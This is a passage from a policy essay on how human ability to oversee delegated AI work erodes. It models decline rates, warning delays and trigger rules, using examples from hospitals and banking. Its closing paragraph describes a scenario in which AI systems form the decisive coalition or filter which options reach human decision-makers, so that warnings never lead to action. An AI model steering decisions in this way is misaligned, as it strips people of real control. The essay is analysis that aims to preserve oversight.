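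Measuring real power would require knowing who sets agendas, who drafts the options and whose advice people follow without checking. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations track the human share of decisive coalitions over time, and that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields. They also want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping expertise and institutional knowledge. A skill account could supply part of that assessment.

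### How much time would a warning give?

Suppose that oversight ability starts at 100, must stay above 60, and shrinks at a constant continuous rate d. It reaches the minimum after

t = ln(100 / 60) / d

years. At 8% a year this takes 6.4 years, and at 20% it takes 2.6 years, less than one cycle of a three-year survey.

The next table assumes that an office tests people at the start and again after three years, and needs a year to publish the results. It also assumes that the government responds at once by funding new training, which takes three years to have any effect.

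| | 8% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| Year 3, next survey | 79 | 55 |
| Year 4, results published | 73 | 45 |
| Year 7, training takes effect | 57 | 25 |

At 20%, the survey shows that the country has already fallen below the minimum. At 8%, the published results look worrying but not disastrous, yet even a government that acts on them immediately is too late. If it waited for another survey to confirm the trend, it would not see those results until year 7.

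A publication delay of one year may be too optimistic, since the World Bank's 2024 edition of its wealth accounts stops at 2020. On the other hand, the constant rates of loss may be too pessimistic, because the loss may level off while people still do some of the work themselves. If the stock levelled off at 75, it would never fall to 60.

To act in time, a government has to respond while the stock is still well above the minimum:

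level at which to act = minimum × e^(d × total delay)

Suppose a yearly test leaves a decline unnoticed for up to a year, publication and a decision take another year, and training takes three. The delay can total five years. If the stock declines by 8% a year, the government must act by the time it falls to about 90. At 20%, the formula gives 163, which is more than the country had to begin with. Faster statistics can't fix this, because training alone takes longer than the 2.6 years available.

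A response that stops the decline at once would help, such as giving people back enough of the work to keep them in practice. This removes the three years of training from the delay, so acting at 90 would be early enough even at 20%. Rebuilding could then take longer without the stock reaching the minimum.

AI systems also change a lot in the three years between surveys. In the Turkish school experiment, reported in 2024, GPT-4 answered practice problems correctly only about half the time. By November 2026, Claude had helped Alpöge find the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An office that tested reviewers against the AI in use during one survey would find a very different system in use by the next, and people might be getting much less practice than it had assumed. Besides running its yearly tests on old errors, the office would have to retest reviewers whenever a major new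 model comes into use.

### Who would act on a warning?

A firm that learns its industry is losing oversight ability may have little reason to respond. Suppose each of ten competing firms could spend £1 million on keeping its reviewers in practice. Each firm's spending makes a failure that would damage the whole industry less likely, which is worth £300,000 to each of the ten firms. Together they gain £3 million for each £1 million spent, but a firm that acts alone loses £700,000. A published warning does not change these amounts, whereas a rule that makes all ten firms spend the money leaves each one £2 million better off.

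States face the same difficulty, and no authority above them can impose such a rule. A government that fears falling behind a rival might accept the loss of oversight. It might also keep the figures secret, because an enemy could learn from them how badly the country would cope if someone disabled its AI systems. An agreement between states would need a way to check compliance. Inspectors could observe drills, for example, though a state could pick its best units to take part.

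A trigger rule sets out in advance what must happen when a measure crosses a given level, so that nobody has to argue for action during a crisis. Since 1991, American banking law has required regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls below set levels. But the US Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that this system had not prevented large losses to the deposit insurance fund after the 2008 crisis, partly because reported capital tends to fall only after a bank is in trouble. A trigger based on skill accounts could fail for the same reason if the accounts are slow to show a decline in skills.

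Triggers can also go off by mistake. Suppose that the true stock is steady at 95, a yearly test has a standard error of 3, and the rule requires action below 90. The chance of a false alarm is about 5% each year, and the chance of at least one in ten years is about 39%. Requiring two low readings in a row would cut the ten-year chance to about 2%, but would delay action by a year. If the stock were declining at a continuous rate of 20% a year, 18% of it would disappear during that year.

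It would be better to match the response to the strength of the evidence. One low reading could require a new test within three months and a temporary halt to further delegation, which would do fairly little harm if the alarm is false. A confirmed fall could require hospitals to return some cases to doctors working without AI and to pay for more training. These steps should depend on test results and drills, because if they depended on shadow prices, an optimistic forecast could delay them.

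The rule must also cover late data. A hospital's permission to use AI for the most critical tasks could expire unless the hospital has recently passed a drill, so that missing a drill would restrict the use of AI instead of just leaving a gap in the record. Hospitals would dislike this, and for many tasks the burden would be greater than the risk justifies, particularly where AI is much safer than the people it replaced. The requirement is easier to defend for a few functions whose loss would be very hard to reverse.

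A government can weaken or abolish a trigger rule whenever the rule becomes inconvenient. If AI systems already make up the decisive coalition, or choose which options reach the people who vote, a warning may never lead to a decision. Trigger rules therefore have to be in force while people can still enforce them, probably before the accounts show any serious loss.
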